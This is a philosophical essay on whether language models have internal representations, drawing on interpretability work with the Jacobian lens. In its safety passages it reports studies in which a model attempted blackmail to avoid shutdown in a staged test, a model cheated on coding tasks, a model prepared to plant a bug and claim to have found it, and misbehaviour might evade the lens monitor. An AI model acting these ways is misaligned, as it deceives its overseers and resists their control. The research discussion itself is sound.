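In the 1980s the philosopher Stephen Stich proposed a more radical replacement, which he called the syntactic theory of mind. Logicians can check a proof without knowing what it is about. For example, they can derive Q from "if P then Q" and P, whatever P and Q stand for. Stich thought psychologists should treat inner states the same way.

Stich (2011), in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, divides the theorist's job into three parts. The theorist specifies a set of abstract formulas, supposes that some scheme matches each person's brain states to those formulas, and then uses formal relations among the formulas to describe which states cause which. The scheme may differ from brain to brain, so two people can be in the same syntactic state while quite different neurons fire. None of this requires the states to be about anything. Elsewhere Stich says that the states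 in such a theory often won't allow any "comfortable ascription of content".

Devitt distinguishes two senses of "form". A word's spelling is a formal property in the strict sense because it belongs to the word by itself, while being a noun is a syntactic property because it depends on the word's role among other words. In a language model, the form of an activation pattern would be its list of numbers, and its syntax would be how that list affects other lists. Two models trained separately will generally have different numbers for everything, so a theory of form alone would have to start again with each model, while a theory of roles might cover both. Under Stich's demanding notion of role, which he calls "fat" syntax, two states belong to the same type only if they interact in much the same way with stimuli and behaviour as well as with other inner states.

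Stich's motives are close to those of the eliminativist in this debate. He regards ordinary talk of content as "projective, context sensitive, observer relative", and argues that competent speakers will say that a state clearly has a certain content in one context and clearly lacks it in another. His official thesis was only that serious science should not invoke beliefs and desires, which leaves open whether they exist. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, describe a stronger eliminativism, on which the folk theory that posits beliefs is so badly false that beliefs do not exist. Applied to language models, this stronger view would be closer to a denial of applicability.

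A drawback of the syntactic theory is that it distinguishes states we would ordinarily count as the same belief. Stich's example is Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind. If a trusted friend had told either of them that there was a fat cat in the room, they would have believed it. But seeing or hearing a cat could give Stich this belief and could not give it to Keller, so the two states differ in fat syntax. Stich concludes that classifying states by content is too coarse for a science of mental processes, but one could equally conclude that classifying them by fat syntax is too fine. Two people who believe that there is a cat in the room have a good deal in common however they found out. For example, both will probably say yes if asked whether there is an animal nearby.

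The same thing could happen with language models. Suppose one model accepts only text and another also accepts images, and each has a direction that responds to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge and makes the model write about it. Photographs can activate only the second model's direction, so the two directions differ in fat syntax. A generalisation that covers both has to classify them more coarsely, and we can do that by saying that both represent the bridge. Egan (1989) objected to Stich on similar grounds, arguing that content-based theories readily explain many behavioural regularities that syntactic theories seem unable to explain. Jerry Fodor, whose views Devitt was examining, expected such regularities wherever different computations produce similar psychological effects. An eliminativist can always define a looser role that both bridge directions share, but it would be hard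 to decide how loose to make it without asking how the two directions relate to the bridge.

Stich warned that his account would not fit well with connectionism. It requires states with sentence-like structure, but interpretability researchers mostly find directions in activation space. For now, an eliminativist can use his method of sorting states by their causal roles, but probably not his sentence-like formulas.

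### Dynamics

Tim van Gelder argued in the 1990s that some systems regulate themselves intelligently without representing or computing anything. His example was the governor that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. Two weighted arms spin with the engine and rise as it speeds up, which closes a valve and slows the engine, so the arms fall again. Van Gelder thought it better to describe this with equations for how the arms' angle and the engine's speed continuously change each other than to say that the angle represents the speed. Anthony Chemero later defended a similar approach to cognition, arguing that when the equations already predict what a system will do, describing it in terms of representations adds nothing to the explanation.

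A dynamical description captures timing, feedback and stability well, but it includes no notion of a state being right or wrong. It also suits some networks better than others. In his comment on Favela and Machery, Harvey mentions a minority of AI researchers, including Beer at Indiana and his own group at Sussex, who build recurrent networks that run in real time. He thinks talk of representation has biased most of the field towards networks that pass signals one way along a pipeline. A language model is such a pipeline during a single prediction, because its later layers do not affect earlier ones. It gets feedback only when the text it has produced becomes part of its input.

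Some of what happens along the pipeline can still be described in dynamical terms. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. In one experiment, they replaced a word in sentences like "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a numerical blend of two countries' embeddings, and varied the blend from entirely one country to entirely the other. In the early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the model, they stayed close to one country's usual pattern or the other's and switched abruptly at a threshold. A dynamicist can call this a tipping point between two stable states, and can identify each state just by naming the word that normally produces it.

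### One finding, rewritten

Gurnee and colleagues speak of representation throughout their paper, so it is a fair test of how much an eliminativist would have to give up. Their main tool is the Jacobian lens. Take a model's activations h at one position in layer ℓ. A small change to h will alter the final layer's activations at that position and later ones, and a matrix of derivatives records by how much. The researchers average this matrix over positions and a thousand texts:

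J_ℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ]

The model's own matrix W_U turns final activations into a score for every token. Each row of the product W_U J_ℓ is a direction in activation space that corresponds to one token. Moving the activations in that direction tends, on average, to make the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later. The researchers read an activation pattern by using these directions to score every token and listing the tokens with the highest scores.

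The researchers gave the model the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and it answered "8". In the middle layers the lens listed "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. The researchers then measured how far the activations extended along the "spider" and "ant" directions and swapped the two values, leaving everything else unchanged. The model now answered "6". They repeated this with 50 similar questions and randomly chosen replacements. The answer changed to match the replacement in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. *J-Space*, a blog post about the paper, tries to reproduce a small example of the method on an open model.

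Gurnee and colleagues say that the model represents the spider on its way to the answer. One could state the finding without "represent", "about", "encode" or "mean": While the model processes the question, its middle-layer activations have a large value along a direction that generally promotes the token "spider". Swapping this value with the value along the direction that promotes "ant" changes the most likely next token from "8" to "6".

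This description loses very little. The lens was already defined causally, and its definition mentions the token "spider" but no spiders. The main control experiment also still works. It tests whether the "spider" direction already contains some of the "8" direction, in which case swapping the animal directions would change the answer directly. Swapping the animal directions takes effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer directions, which suggests an intermediate step. The researchers count "6" as a success because ants have six legs, which seems to rely on content. An eliminativist can instead require that the altered model give the same answer as the unaltered model gives when the question names an ant.

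Another experiment tests whether one explanation can cover many inputs. The researchers swapped the directions for France and China in questions about the capital, the language and the continent, and the same swap changed all three answers to those for China. A realist will say that the model now represents the country as China. The eliminativist can also give a single explanation, by saying that the altered pattern does whatever the pattern produced by the word "China" normally does. This applies Stich's idea of sorting states by their roles.

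The exchange was also less general than the example suggests. Across countries, months, animals and number words, it produced the expected answer in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It failed more often where the original direction had been only weakly active. Measuring the direction's strength therefore predicts the failures fairly well, while saying that the direction represents France does not help to predict them. A realist can reply that a direction for a single token is only part of the vehicle, and Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the lens captures the model's concepts incompletely.

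In one case the causal description is better. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". The model then named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to do so. Saying that the model represents the passage as French doesn't fit both results, and neither does saying that it represents the passage as Spanish. Someone who describes only which outputs each pattern affects avoids this problem, though a realist could say that the model has two representations of the language and uses them for different tasks.

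The notion of error is harder to replace. During a safety test of Opus 4.5, an auditor returned made-up search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them in its reply. While it read them, the lens listed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", and Gurnee and colleagues write that the model had "(correctly) identified" an attempt to manipulate it. Rewriting this without talk of representation removes the word "correctly" and leaves only the claim that the model's activations extended far along the directions for those words while it processed text that was in fact fabricated.

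Suppose the same pattern had appeared while the model read genuine results. A realist who attributes the content *fabricated* to the pattern will say that the model was wrong about the results. The eliminativist can say that the pattern usually accompanies fabricated text but this time accompanied genuine text. But that makes the pattern a natural sign, like smoke, and smoke without fire is not a mistake. Calling the pattern a false alarm requires a standard for when it *ought* to appear. An auditor can supply that standard by checking the pattern against a list of texts known to be fabricated, but then the error belongs to the auditor's detector rather than to the model.

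Beckmann and Queloz report another way to set a standard for error. If training has given a state the function of representing something, then it is an error for the state to activate for anything else. An eliminativist could call this a malfunction and avoid the word "misrepresentation". But if the malfunction consists in failing to track fabricated text, calling it a malfunction still attributes content to the state.

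The rewriting does help in one way, because removing "identified" makes it easier to see that a causal claim still needs a test. Gurnee and colleagues say that the model's recognition of the manipulation *led* it to leave the results out of its reply. In their account of this case, they cite what the lens listed but describe no intervention.

### Keeping the word with less commitment

Three milder views share some of the eliminativist's doubts but keep talk of representation.

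In her later work, Egan separates a computational theory from the gloss that theorists put on it. The theory specifies what mathematical function a mechanism computes, how it does so, and what in the environment makes computing it useful. Saying that a state is about an edge or a fly belongs to the gloss. In the spider case, the theory would contain only the matrices, the vectors, and facts about the texts the model deals with. The gloss would add that the model works out which animal spins webs. Egan keeps the gloss because it shows how the computation amounts to answering the question, which is what needed explaining. Egan's *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* says that people could interpret the activations of neural networks as contentful but that the activations "do not wear such interpretations on their sleeves". A gloss can be definite once the theorist has said what needs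 explaining, though an eliminativist may take its reliance on the theorist's interests as a sign that the word "representation" is unclear.

Fictionalism allows that a statement can be worth making without being true. Financial reporters say that the market expects a rate cut, although nobody thinks that the market has expectations. The phrase summarizes many trades and helps readers know what to look out for. A fictionalist about language models would likewise keep saying "the model represents a spider" without taking it to be true, because the pretence helps people reason. Since fictionalists find the claim clear enough to call untrue, they are closer to the person who denies applicability than to the eliminativist.

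An instrumentalist judges a description by how well it helps people predict and control things, and does not ask whether it is true. Williams and colleagues recommend a similar approach to dividing a network into parts. They doubt that any one division is uniquely correct, and would judge each by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Many researchers, by contrast, think there are true features still to be found when a common method finds more or fewer features depending on the experimenter's settings. An instrumentalist would extend the approach to content, and keep the label "spider" as long as it helped predict what an exchange would do. Williams and colleagues do not go that far, because they take representations to be components whose function really is to carry content.

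If any of these views is right, the eliminativist's fourth premise is doubtful, because each view gives the word "representation" a use that the view's defenders would rather keep. But these views, like the comparison between traffic and fluids, give realists little support.

### What practical work needs

To steer a model, engineers need to know only what amplifying a direction causes, not what the direction represents. If they amplify one and the model brings every conversation round to the Golden Gate Bridge, they need a name for that direction, but "direction 4,217" is enough.

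Much safety research can also be described without talk of representation. Gurnee and colleagues placed Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario where an AI assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. While it read the scenario, the lens listed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for these words and others like them, the share of runs in which the model described the scenario as a test in its written reasoning fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Every step in this description is causal. The researchers relied on what "fake" means in English when they chose directions by their words, but an eliminativist about activations can accept that English words have meanings.

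Screening can rely on correlations. The same researchers examined a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and counted how often the lens listed words like "trick" and "secretly" as the model began to answer 40 ordinary coding requests. The lens listed these words often for the cheating model and almost never for a comparison model without that training. A difference in counts is enough reason to inspect a model more closely.

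Content becomes hard to avoid when an auditor is looking for deception. The lens listed "fake" when Sonnet 4.5 read the staged blackmail scenario and when Opus 4.5 read the fabricated search results. It also listed "fake" in an audit of Opus 4.6, when the model had failed to find a bug in some software and was about to insert one and present it as a discovery. The model itself was deceiving someone only in this last case. An auditor who merely counts the word will treat all three cases alike. To tell them apart, the auditor needs to know *what* the model takes to be fake: the scenario, somebody else's search results, or its own bug. The lens gives little help with this because it lists words without showing how they combine, a limitation that Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge.

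An eliminativist can try to separate the cases by testing further what triggers each pattern and what changes when someone removes it. With enough tests, an auditor might learn to flag the planted bug and ignore the rest. The auditor could then predict which replies will mislead people, which is most of what a monitor is for, but that would not settle whether the model lied. Williams and colleagues list it as an open problem whether advanced models have the mental states that lying requires, and at least one of those seems to be taking something to be false. Without any notion of content, an auditor could not ask whether a model had such a state.

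The loss might also matter when a model does something new. If a pattern only correlates with known cases of deception, an auditor has little reason to expect it in an untested kind. If the pattern represents the model's own statement as false, the auditor has some reason to expect it whenever the model says something it takes to be untrue. But that reason is only as good as the evidence that the pattern has this content, and it doesn't guarantee detection. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised misbehaviour might bypass the directions their lens reads, and that a plan whose central idea has no single-token name might not show up clearly.

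## Which definitions can support a denial?

Even if auditors need the notion of content, language models might have no states with content. Someone who denies applicability thinks models have none, and that researchers are wrong to say, for example, that a model represents the subject of a sentence as plural. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, calls this an error theory about representational explanations. She says that if it were true, we could still explain a model at the lowest level, by how it transforms its lists of numbers, and at the highest, by which inputs lead to which outputs. But there would be no true explanation in between, in terms of what the model works out about the input along the way. Harding finds it more plausible that models do have representations, but she thinks nobody can argue for either answer without an account of what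 a representation is.

### What a denial has to establish

A denier doesn't need a complete definition. To show that a figure is not a square, it is enough to count five sides, because having four sides is necessary for being a square. A denier similarly needs only one necessary condition, and the argument then has three premises:

1. "Representation" has a clear meaning.
2. Nothing is a representation unless it meets a certain condition.
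3. No state of a language model meets that condition.

We can test whether a condition is necessary for representation on cases that both sides already accept, such as maps. "Being made of neurons" fails this test because it would exclude every map as well as every language model. Some more plausible conditions also fail, such as the condition that a state can represent only what causes it. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, recall Dennis Stampe's example of a barometer. Its reading represents the coming storm, but the storm does not cause the reading, since a drop in air pressure causes both.

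Deniers must also say how much they are denying. A single counterexample would refute the claim that no state of any language model is a representation. Since nobody can inspect every state of every model, defending this claim requires an argument from something all models share, such as how engineers train them. A narrower claim, such as that models represent nothing outside language, could still be true if they represent grammar.

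The general denial is therefore most vulnerable on grammar, and a single grammatical state can be used to test whether each account would count it as a representation. The "plural state" is the pattern of activation that a probe classifies as "plural subject" while a model processes "The keys to the cabinet". Suppose the experimental results are everything a realist could hope for. The probe is right 90% of the time on sentences of many kinds, and shifting the pattern to its singular counterpart changes the predicted verb from "are" to "is". Occasionally the pattern also occurs after a singular subject, as in "The key to the cabinets", and the model then writes "are".

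### Yetman's sufficient conditions

Yetman's account concerns an internal state R of a system S and a feature z, which can be anything from a city's street plan to a property of the input. R represents z if:

- *Information:* R carries information about z.
- *Exploitability:* S can exploit this information.
- *Behaviour:* S's exploiting the information enables S's robust z-related behaviour.
- *Role:* R plays a mechanistic role in that behaviour.

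For Yetman, any mutual information above zero satisfies the information condition. "Enables" is deliberately weak too, since a traveller's glasses enable her to navigate just as her map does. The exploitability condition is more selective, because S's behaviour must be able to depend on R in a way that fits what R is supposed to be about. Behaviour is robust if it would withstand small changes in circumstances, including changes that never happen. A state plays a mechanistic role if it is one of the causes in the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

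The plural state passes this test because the probe recovers 0.53 bits of information about the subject's number, the verb changes when the state changes, and the state helps the model make verbs agree in many kinds of sentence.

But if the state had failed to meet Yetman's four conditions, perhaps because it worked only in short sentences, a denier could not conclude that it was not a representation. Yetman offers the conditions as jointly sufficient, stays neutral on whether they are necessary, and doubts that a full analysis of representation is possible. Being born in Canada to Canadian parents is enough to make someone a Canadian citizen, but a person born in Peru may have become one too. Similarly, a state that doesn't meet Yetman's conditions might still be a representation for some other reason. The account can therefore support the claim that a model has representations, but using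 it to deny that claim requires further argument.

A denier could argue that one of the four is necessary for representation. Information looks like the best candidate, but a representation can be about something that doesn't exist, as *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) points out. A map of Atlantis is still a map, but it can't carry information about the streets of Atlantis, because there are none. A denier might apply the condition only to basic representations, from which people build maps of imaginary places, but would then have to defend that restriction. Role has a similar problem if it means playing a part in actual behaviour, since Machery's map of Paris, buried in his garden, guides nobody and is still a map of Paris.

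### Being able to be wrong

Harding proposes three conditions. They apply to a system S that performs a task D, such as choosing the right verb for each of a set of sentences. A pattern of activations represents a property Z of the inputs if:

- *Information:* the pattern bears information about Z.
- *Use:* S uses this information to perform D.
- *Misrepresentation:* it is possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent Z for some input in D.

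The "pattern" here is the collection of activations that the task's inputs produce, with one list of numbers for each input. A single list cannot carry mutual information, because a constant has no entropy. The model's activations after "The keys to the cabinet" carry information about whether the subject is singular or plural only because other sentences would have produced different activations.

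Harding also ties representation to a task, so a state may represent something for one task and not for another. After researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the model named a French author for a Spanish passage but continued the passage in Spanish. On Harding's account, the swapped direction could represent the passage's language when the model names an author but not when it continues the text. Yetman objects that a representation should help explain more than one task, just as having a map of Toronto should help explain trips between any two points in the city. If representation is relative to tasks, a denier has to check more than one, because a state that fails Harding's conditions for one task may meet them for another.

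Harding's misrepresentation condition is still a better tool for a denier than anything on Yetman's list. She calls her conditions building blocks and says we should not read them as necessary and sufficient, although engineers could treat them roughly that way in many experiments. A denier therefore has to argue that a representation must be able to be wrong, but there is a good argument for this. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) notes that even high mutual information is not enough for representation. Without the possibility of error, nothing seems to separate a representation from a natural sign, such as the rings of a tree.

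Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem shows why this possibility is hard to secure. Suppose a brain state usually occurs when someone sees a dog, but sometimes when they see a horse in poor light. We would like to say that the state represents dogs and misrepresents the horse. But the state correlates even better with "dog, or horse in poor light", and if it represents that, it is never wrong. Landau and Keren argue that correlation alone cannot decide between these contents. The plural state raises the same problem. It correlates with plural subjects, but correlates better with "plural subject, or singular subject with a misleading noun nearby". A denier can say that nothing in the model makes "plural subject" the right description, and that the state is therefore not mistaken when it occurs after "The key to the cabinets".

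#### Yetman's objection

Yetman rejects the misrepresentation condition. Harding argues for it on the grounds that, because representation helps explain a system's successes, misrepresentation should help explain its failures. Yetman replies that neither explains anything alone. A traveller who always lines up the compass rose backwards will reliably get lost with a perfect map, while a driver who keeps to the highways will do fine with a map of Toronto that gets only the highways right. Since a map's accuracy doesn't determine whether its user succeeds, Yetman sees no need to include misrepresentation in a test for representation.

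These examples weaken Harding's motivation for the condition but not the condition itself. She already allows that misrepresentation usually, though not always, makes a system do worse, and the highway driver could be one of the exceptions. More importantly, both maps can be wrong, and the driver's map *is* wrong about most of the city. To show that the condition is unnecessary, Yetman needs a representation that could not be mistaken. Yetman proposes knowledge in a footnote, since it is surely a kind of representation and nobody can know something false. But a horse that lost would not be the winner, and the horse that won could still have lost. Similarly, a state of mind that amounts to knowledge could have been a false belief if the world had been different.

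*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) treats the condition as redundant for the representations it studies, which mark statements as true or false. Anything that can mark a statement as true can also mark a false one as true by accident. This seems right, but it won't persuade a denier, who doubts that the state marks statements as true or false at all.

#### Whose mistake is it?

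The denier still has to show that models fail the condition, and whether they do depends on what sets the standard of correctness. On Harding's account, a representation is incorrect, roughly, if the parts of the model that come after it, working as they usually do, treat the input as having a property it lacks. For example, when the later layers treat the subject of "The key to the cabinets" as plural and produce "are", the output is a mistake relative to the task of writing grammatical English, and that mistake makes the state that led to it incorrect.

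*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same three conditions to a small network that must determine, as one step in its task, whether two faces show the same expression. In one case, it seems natural to say that part of the network misrepresents two inputs as the same, and perhaps that this helps explain why the network gives the wrong label.

In both examples, researchers chose the task. Harding explicitly stipulates it to avoid the question of whether language models have tasks of their own that involve the world. But a model's first round of training rewards it for predicting what people write, and people do write "the key to the cabinets are". If prediction is the task, giving "are" some probability is correct, and it's no longer obvious that the plural state is an error. A denier can then say that the researcher supplies the standard, just as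 the auditor did for the "fake" pattern.

*Is there a future for AI without representation?* gives the example of a rock in the sun, which carries information about the temperature just as a thermometer does. It is natural to say that only the thermometer has the function of representing temperature, but it may do so only for the people who read it. A denier who takes this possibility seriously will tighten the condition and require that the standard of correctness come from the system itself, not from its makers or users.

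A paper map also fails the tightened condition, because it gets its standard of correctness from the people who print and use it. The denier therefore can't use maps as agreed cases and needs an example like the squirrel's internal stand-in for the bird feeder, which nobody printed or reads. If the squirrel's state can be wrong by a standard of its own, we need to know where that standard comes from. The best-known answer is the squirrel's history, including its evolution and what it has learned.

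### A history of selection

Ruth Millikan is the philosopher most associated with teleosemantics, the view that what a state represents depends on its function, and that its function comes from its history. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped earlier hearts persist and get copied. Likewise, a brain state has a function if states of its kind persisted because they helped the animal respond to something, and it represents whatever it has the function of responding to.

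This solves the disjunction problem. If the dog state persisted because it helped people deal with dogs, then it represents dogs, and it is wrong when a horse triggers it, however often that happens. Deniers can also use Millikan's condition, because it is meant to be necessary. Without the right history, a state has no function and so can't misrepresent anything. Squirrels meet the condition, and language models, which never evolved, seem not to.

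Goldstein and Levinstein reply that training is a kind of selection. Weights that help the model predict tend to stay, much as traits that help an animal survive tend to spread. Mutations are random, whereas training changes the weights in the direction that improves prediction. They think this difference doesn't matter to teleosemantics, because both processes create a goal, and with it a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

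Activations could get their functions from the weights that produce them, just as an animal's perceptual states get theirs from inherited mechanisms. A denier can object that training selects weights, while the plural state is only a passing pattern of activation. But brains are no different in this respect, since natural selection works on genes and perceptual states last only for moments.

A definition that gives history a central place doesn't have to require natural selection. Fred Dretske, whose theory also gives history that place, held that a state represents what it carried information about by the end of a learning period, as Goldstein and Levinstein report, and learning happens in one individual. A definition that required natural selection would imply that a person couldn't come to represent anything by learning, which hardly anyone accepts. This helps answer the objection that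 natural selection chooses among many competing individuals, whereas training improves a single model. Another part of the answer is that models compete as well, as Harding observes, and the less successful ones soon fall out of use.

A more promising objection is that training selects models for predicting words, not for representing anything. Herrmann and Levinstein answer a similar argument about whether models track the truth. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but tracking the truth sometimes helped them do that, so it doesn't follow that we never track it. Likewise, a model selected for predicting words may do so by representing things. The plural state helps the model predict verbs because it tends to occur with plural subjects, and this is also the best explanation of why training kept the weights that produce it. On Millikan's account, then, the plural state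 plausibly represents the subject as plural, and it is wrong when it occurs after "The key to the cabinets", where the subject is singular.

The same reasoning might support a more limited denial. A trained network can contain patterns that correlate with something even though the correlation never helped it predict, just as the noise of a heart correlates with its pumping. Such a pattern has no function, so on Millikan's account it represents nothing, even if a probe can decode it perfectly. To deny that a given state is a representation, one would therefore have to ask whether it helped the model predict during training, which can't be determined from a probe's accuracy.

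#### The lucky duplicate

Donald Davidson's Swampman is the standard problem for the history condition. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a living person. The duplicate walks and talks as the original would, but it has no history, so on Millikan's account its states represent nothing.

In a version for language models, an engineer fills a file with random numbers that happen to match a trained model's weights exactly. The two models respond identically to every prompt, probe and intervention, but under the history condition only the trained model has representations. (An ordinary copy of the trained model would also have them, since copying passes on the history, as reproduction does.) A denier who relies on history must therefore accept that experiments on a model's activations can't alone settle whether it has representations, because the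 decisive evidence is how its weights came about.

Some people take Swampman to refute the condition, because whatever explains the original's behaviour seems to explain the duplicate's too. If they are right, the condition is not necessary for having representations, and a denier cannot use it to argue that models lack them. Others accept that Swampman has no representations. Either way, trained models differ from Swampman because they have a history.

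Nicholas Shea's varitel semantics keeps a role for history but requires less of it. As Harding describes it, the theory starts from a *task function*, something that a system does robustly and that selection or learning has stabilised. A component of the system represents a property if it correlates with that property and the information it carries as a result helps to explain how the system performs its task function. The correlation must also hold for a single underlying reason, not by coincidence. Shea accepts that Swampman represents nothing at first. But, as Landau and Keren explain, its states can acquire content once it begins to learn from its successes and failures.

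The plural state also passes Shea's test, because training stabilised the model's skill at predicting verbs, and the correlation between the plural state and plural subjects helps explain that skill. But Harding notes that models go through several stages of training with different goals, and can also learn a new pattern from examples in a prompt, with no change to their weights. She finds it unclear whether learning within a prompt counts as stabilising anything. If it does not, a state whose usefulness depends entirely on the prompt might fail the test.

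Correlation is only one way for a state to qualify as a representation. In *Naturalising Representational Content*, Shea argues for pluralism about content, the view that different representations may have content for different reasons. He allows that a state can represent something because their structures correspond, as distances on a map correspond to distances in a city, provided that the system exploits the correspondence. If he is right, no single kind of relation to the world is necessary, so someone who denies that language models have representations would have to rule out each kind.

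### A job that only a representation does

Ramsey's complaint about connectionism suggests a stricter requirement, that a state must recognisably function as a representation within the system, as a map does when a traveller consults it instead of the streets.

The position of a refrigerator's light switch carries information about whether the door is open, and the light depends on this information. The switch also meets Yetman's other conditions if we count turning on the light as door-related behaviour, since the light comes on whether someone opens the door slowly or quickly, and the switch is part of the mechanism. It can also go wrong, because a switch that sticks will leave the light on behind a closed door. Yet few people would say that a refrigerator represents its door as open. The switch seems to be a relay that the door pushes and that then completes a circuit.

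A denier can say that the plural state is a relay too, because a plural noun triggers it and it makes "are" more likely. A realist will reply that number alone doesn't determine the verb. The model has to combine number with tense to choose between "are" and "were", and may have to keep number available across a dozen intervening words. That looks more like using stored information than triggering a switch. But a refrigerator whose light came on only when the door was open and the kitchen was dark would also combine two states, and it still wouldn't seem to represent anything. Adding connections makes the relay more complicated without showing when it becomes a representation.

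Ramsey's demand is the strictest of these conditions but also the least exact. Maps clearly meet it, switches clearly don't, and the plural state falls somewhere in between. A denier who uses it against language models has to describe the distinctive job precisely enough to show that the plural state doesn't do it. Until then, the denial lacks its first premise, that "representation" has a clear meaning, and the denier is in much the same position as the eliminativist.

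### Has someone made the test too easy?

Deniers can also use the refrigerator example against realists. If a switch can meet Yetman's conditions, perhaps language models meet them only because the conditions are so weak. The role condition excludes a great deal, such as the information about the printer that an expert could get from a map's ink, but it doesn't exclude relays. Yetman also leaves out the condition on error, which might have made the test harder to pass.

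Yetman could answer with a stricter definition of "robust". A sentence about a spring and a circuit fully explains the refrigerator, but no short physical explanation covers all the squirrel's routes to the feeder. Harding likewise connects talk of representation with tasks that cannot be clearly explained without it. The stricter definition would exclude the refrigerator's switch. It would also make the case for representation in language models depend on there being no equally good explanation of a different kind, which Yetman's four conditions, as written, do not require.

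Goldstein and Levinstein face a similar complaint. They take five conditions from different theories and argue that language models meet all of them:

- internal states carry information about the world;
- these states cause the system's behaviour;
- reasoning with them follows patterns familiar from everyday psychology;
- their structure mirrors the structure of what they represent;
- they arose through a process of selection.

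They concede that even a Roomba robot vacuum may meet some of the conditions to some degree, but reply that language models meet them to a higher degree.

Their strategy is useful against a denier who hasn't yet chosen a condition, because it is meant to rule out the likeliest choices in advance. But it can make a single state seem to meet more conditions than it does. Their evidence that states cause behaviour comes largely from a model trained on the board game Othello, while their evidence for structure comes from how models relate words for colours and directions. A theory that combines several conditions requires a single state to meet them all. The plural state carries information, causes behaviour and arose through training. But it has only two values, so it has hardly any structure that could mirror anything, and choosing a verb isn't much like everyday reasoning.

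This disqualifies the plural state only if representation requires structure or reasoning, and it seems not to require structure, at least. In the story of Paul Revere, one lantern in a church tower meant that the British were coming by land, and two meant by sea. The lanterns represented the route without resembling it in any interesting way.

A realist can be accused of weakening the conditions for representation until language models pass, and a denier of adding conditions until they fail. The best protection is to choose the conditions before asking about language models, based on what they do elsewhere, such as helping to explain squirrels' behaviour or distinguish maps from tree rings. Harding tries to do this by using conditions that philosophers of cognitive science already widely endorse. A weak definition need not be wrong, but we learn less from the fact that something meets it.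 If refrigerators meet it, learning that language models do too gives us little reason to explain the models' behaviour as we explain a squirrel's.

### Representation without belief

Many people who say that language models represent nothing may really mean that models don't believe anything. That is a different denial, and an easier one to defend, because belief requires more. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for an internal state of a language model to count as belief-like:

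- *Accuracy:* what a probe decodes from it is mostly true on questions where we should expect the model to know the answer.
- *Coherence:* it is consistent when someone rephrases, negates or combines statements. A model that believes that Paris is in France should not also believe that Paris is not in France.
- *Uniformity:* the model marks truth in the same way across subjects, so that a method which works for statements about cities also works for statements about numbers.
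- *Use:* the model relies on the state, as one relies on a belief, to decide what to write.

To illustrate use, they imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If researchers shift the model's activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, and the model then recommends the newspaper, this is some evidence that the activation was working as a belief.

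All four conditions come in degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein chose them partly for their usefulness to people who study models. This matters most for uniformity. A model might track the truth with one code for geography and another for arithmetic. They allow that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but it would lack a single belief-like representation that researchers could read across subjects. They mention some weak evidence that current models are like this, since the direction that separates true from false can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. A denier could use such evidence to argue that a model has no general representation of truth. It wouldn't show that the model has no representations, and the separate codes might themselves represent truth about particular subjects.

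The plural state marks a subject as plural but doesn't mark any statement as true, so it is not a belief-like representation of this kind. Tests of accuracy about cities or coherence under negation therefore don't apply to it. Yetman treats beliefs as a subtype of representation, and on that view the plural state could still be a representation even if the model has no beliefs.

The difference also matters to an auditor who suspects a model of lying. On a list of settled facts, a state that tracks truth is hard to tell apart from one that tracks what most people in the West believe, because the two nearly always agree. Either state might represent something. But a model lies only if it takes what it says to be false, so an auditor who relied on the state that tracks popular opinion would mistake the model's sincere disagreement with most people for lying.

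## Could a language model work without representations?

A language model writes "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", and it answers questions that nobody has asked before. If none of its states represents anything, for whatever reason, something else must explain this success. Yetman's case that models have representations rests largely on ruling out the main alternative explanation, that a model only retrieves stored answers. A denier with a better alternative could resist that argument without disputing any of Yetman's four conditions.

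### Stored answers

A look-up table, such as the multiplication table on a classroom wall, pairs each input with an output. If the table stops at 12 × 12, as in Yetman's example, it doesn't include 13 × 12, but someone who has learned to multiply can work out the answer.

In principle, a table could do everything a language model does. A model accepts a limited number of tokens, so it has finitely many possible inputs, and a table could list each with the right output. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds conversations this way, and Beckmann and Queloz describe a sceptical view on which language models are real-world approximations of it. But such a table would be impossibly large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of those prompts are gibberish, but the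 sensible ones still far outnumber everything people have written down. A table compiled from a model's training data would therefore have no entry for most of what the model's users type.

A smaller table stores only short sequences. An n-gram model counts how often each word follows each sequence of n − 1 words, and predicts the next word from those counts. If n is 3, the model uses only "the cabinet" to predict the word after "The keys to the cabinet". "Is" probably follows "the cabinet" more often than "are" does, so the model gets the verb wrong. A larger n would include "keys", but most long sequences are rare, and many that people will write tomorrow have never occurred before.

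Critics often describe language models in terms that suggest a lookup table. Emily Bender and others wrote in 2021 that a language model works by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data. Yetman notes that this might mean only that models produce text by combining tokens according to how they occur together. That is true, but it doesn't explain how models do this. The description counts against the view that models have representations only if it means that models take their continuations from a stored list.

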